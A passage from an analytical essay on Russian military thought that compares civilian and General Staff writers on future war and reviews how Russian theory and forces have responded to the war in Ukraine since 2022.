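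Larina and Ovchinsky do not say what Russia should build. Gerasimov's 2018 speech, by contrast, described work on a system that could cut the time between finding a target and striking it by a factor of 2.5, a figure that engineers can check. Popov and Khamzatov fall between the two. They write mainly for General Staff officers but avoid the form of a textbook, and they praise Ivan Blokh, who wrote a six-volume study of future war in 1898 without any military education. By their argument, the background of *Mirovoyna*'s editors would be no reason to ignore them.

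Gareev's 2005 complaint is more damaging to *Mirovoyna*. He held that any study of future war must begin with historical experience, and Larina and Ovchinsky's article analyses no campaigns.

Professional journals can also publish poorly supported claims. In 2015 Chekinov and Bogdanov suggested in *Military Thought*, a journal of the Defence Ministry, that unconventional weapons might cause earthquakes and typhoons. No country is known to have such weapons. Andrey Konurov and Aleksandr Voronin, researchers at the General Staff's academy, wrote in 2018 that the poor of Africa, Asia and Latin America might soon be declared not human, to prepare for wars in which many of them would die. They also cited the Snowden affair as an example of total surveillance. Larina and Ovchinsky's speculation about the NSA is fairly restrained compared with these articles.

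Military and civilian writers also start from many of the same assumptions. Wawrzeniuk and Göransson found overwhelming agreement among Russian military scholars that Western attempts to gain at Russia's expense would trigger the next war. Thomas found that the Kremlin and the General Staff used similar language, with both Putin and Gerasimov warning of a "fifth column" of internal enemies. If Larina and Ovchinsky sound like officers on these points, it may only be because these views were widespread.

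### Military thinking since 2022

The full-scale invasion of Ukraine severely tested these forecasts. In 2017 Kruglov and a co-author had ruled out a large-scale war. Popov and Khamzatov thought a large conventional attack on Russia unlikely, which is a different claim, but they and most of the journal writers were watching for a war started by the West, and it was Russia that started the war in Ukraine. Chekinov and Bogdanov had expected the opening period of a war with a capable enemy to last at least a month and the closing period to be as short as possible, but after three years the fighting in Ukraine had not ended.

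Much of the earlier writing drew on the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Popov and Khamzatov devote a long essay to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Larina and Ovchinsky begin with the American defeats in both countries. SCEEUS's *Russia's Way of War* (2025) argues that the war in Ukraine is very different from the "future war" those wars suggested, because the two armies are at roughly the same technological level. Popov and Khamzatov foresaw an age of long, slow conflicts, though, which fits Ukraine better than a prediction of quick victory would. They attributed those conflicts to the interests of a few geopolitical forces and "global elites", much as Larina and Ovchinsky blame a supranational elite.

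Yet Russian military theory has changed surprisingly little. In a study for the American defence research organisation CNA, Petersen, Schwartz and Rosa-Hernandez (2025) found that most Russian military thinkers see the war in Ukraine as confirming what they already believed. They blame Russia's failures mainly on poor planning and unexpected Western support for Ukraine. They accept that drones and other sensors have created a "transparent battlefield", where troops who gather for an attack are quickly seen and hit, but they hope to restore large manoeuvres with a bigger army and by suppressing the enemy's sensors and weapons. They also look to artificial intelligence, better uncrewed systems and new tactics. Petersen and colleagues call this mixture "confirmation bias and technological fetishism".

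Their study covers conventional operations, so it cannot show whether Russian officers have changed their minds about behavioural or information war. They find that breaking an opponent's will to fight remains part of the Russian theory of victory, although Russia's missile and drone strikes have failed to break Ukraine's will.

The army has changed far more than the theory. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military* (2025) describes how the army has reorganised its units, equipment and tactics at every level for positional war, in which the front moves slowly. The theorists in the CNA study want to restore large manoeuvres, but the institute doubts that the army can still carry them out effectively.
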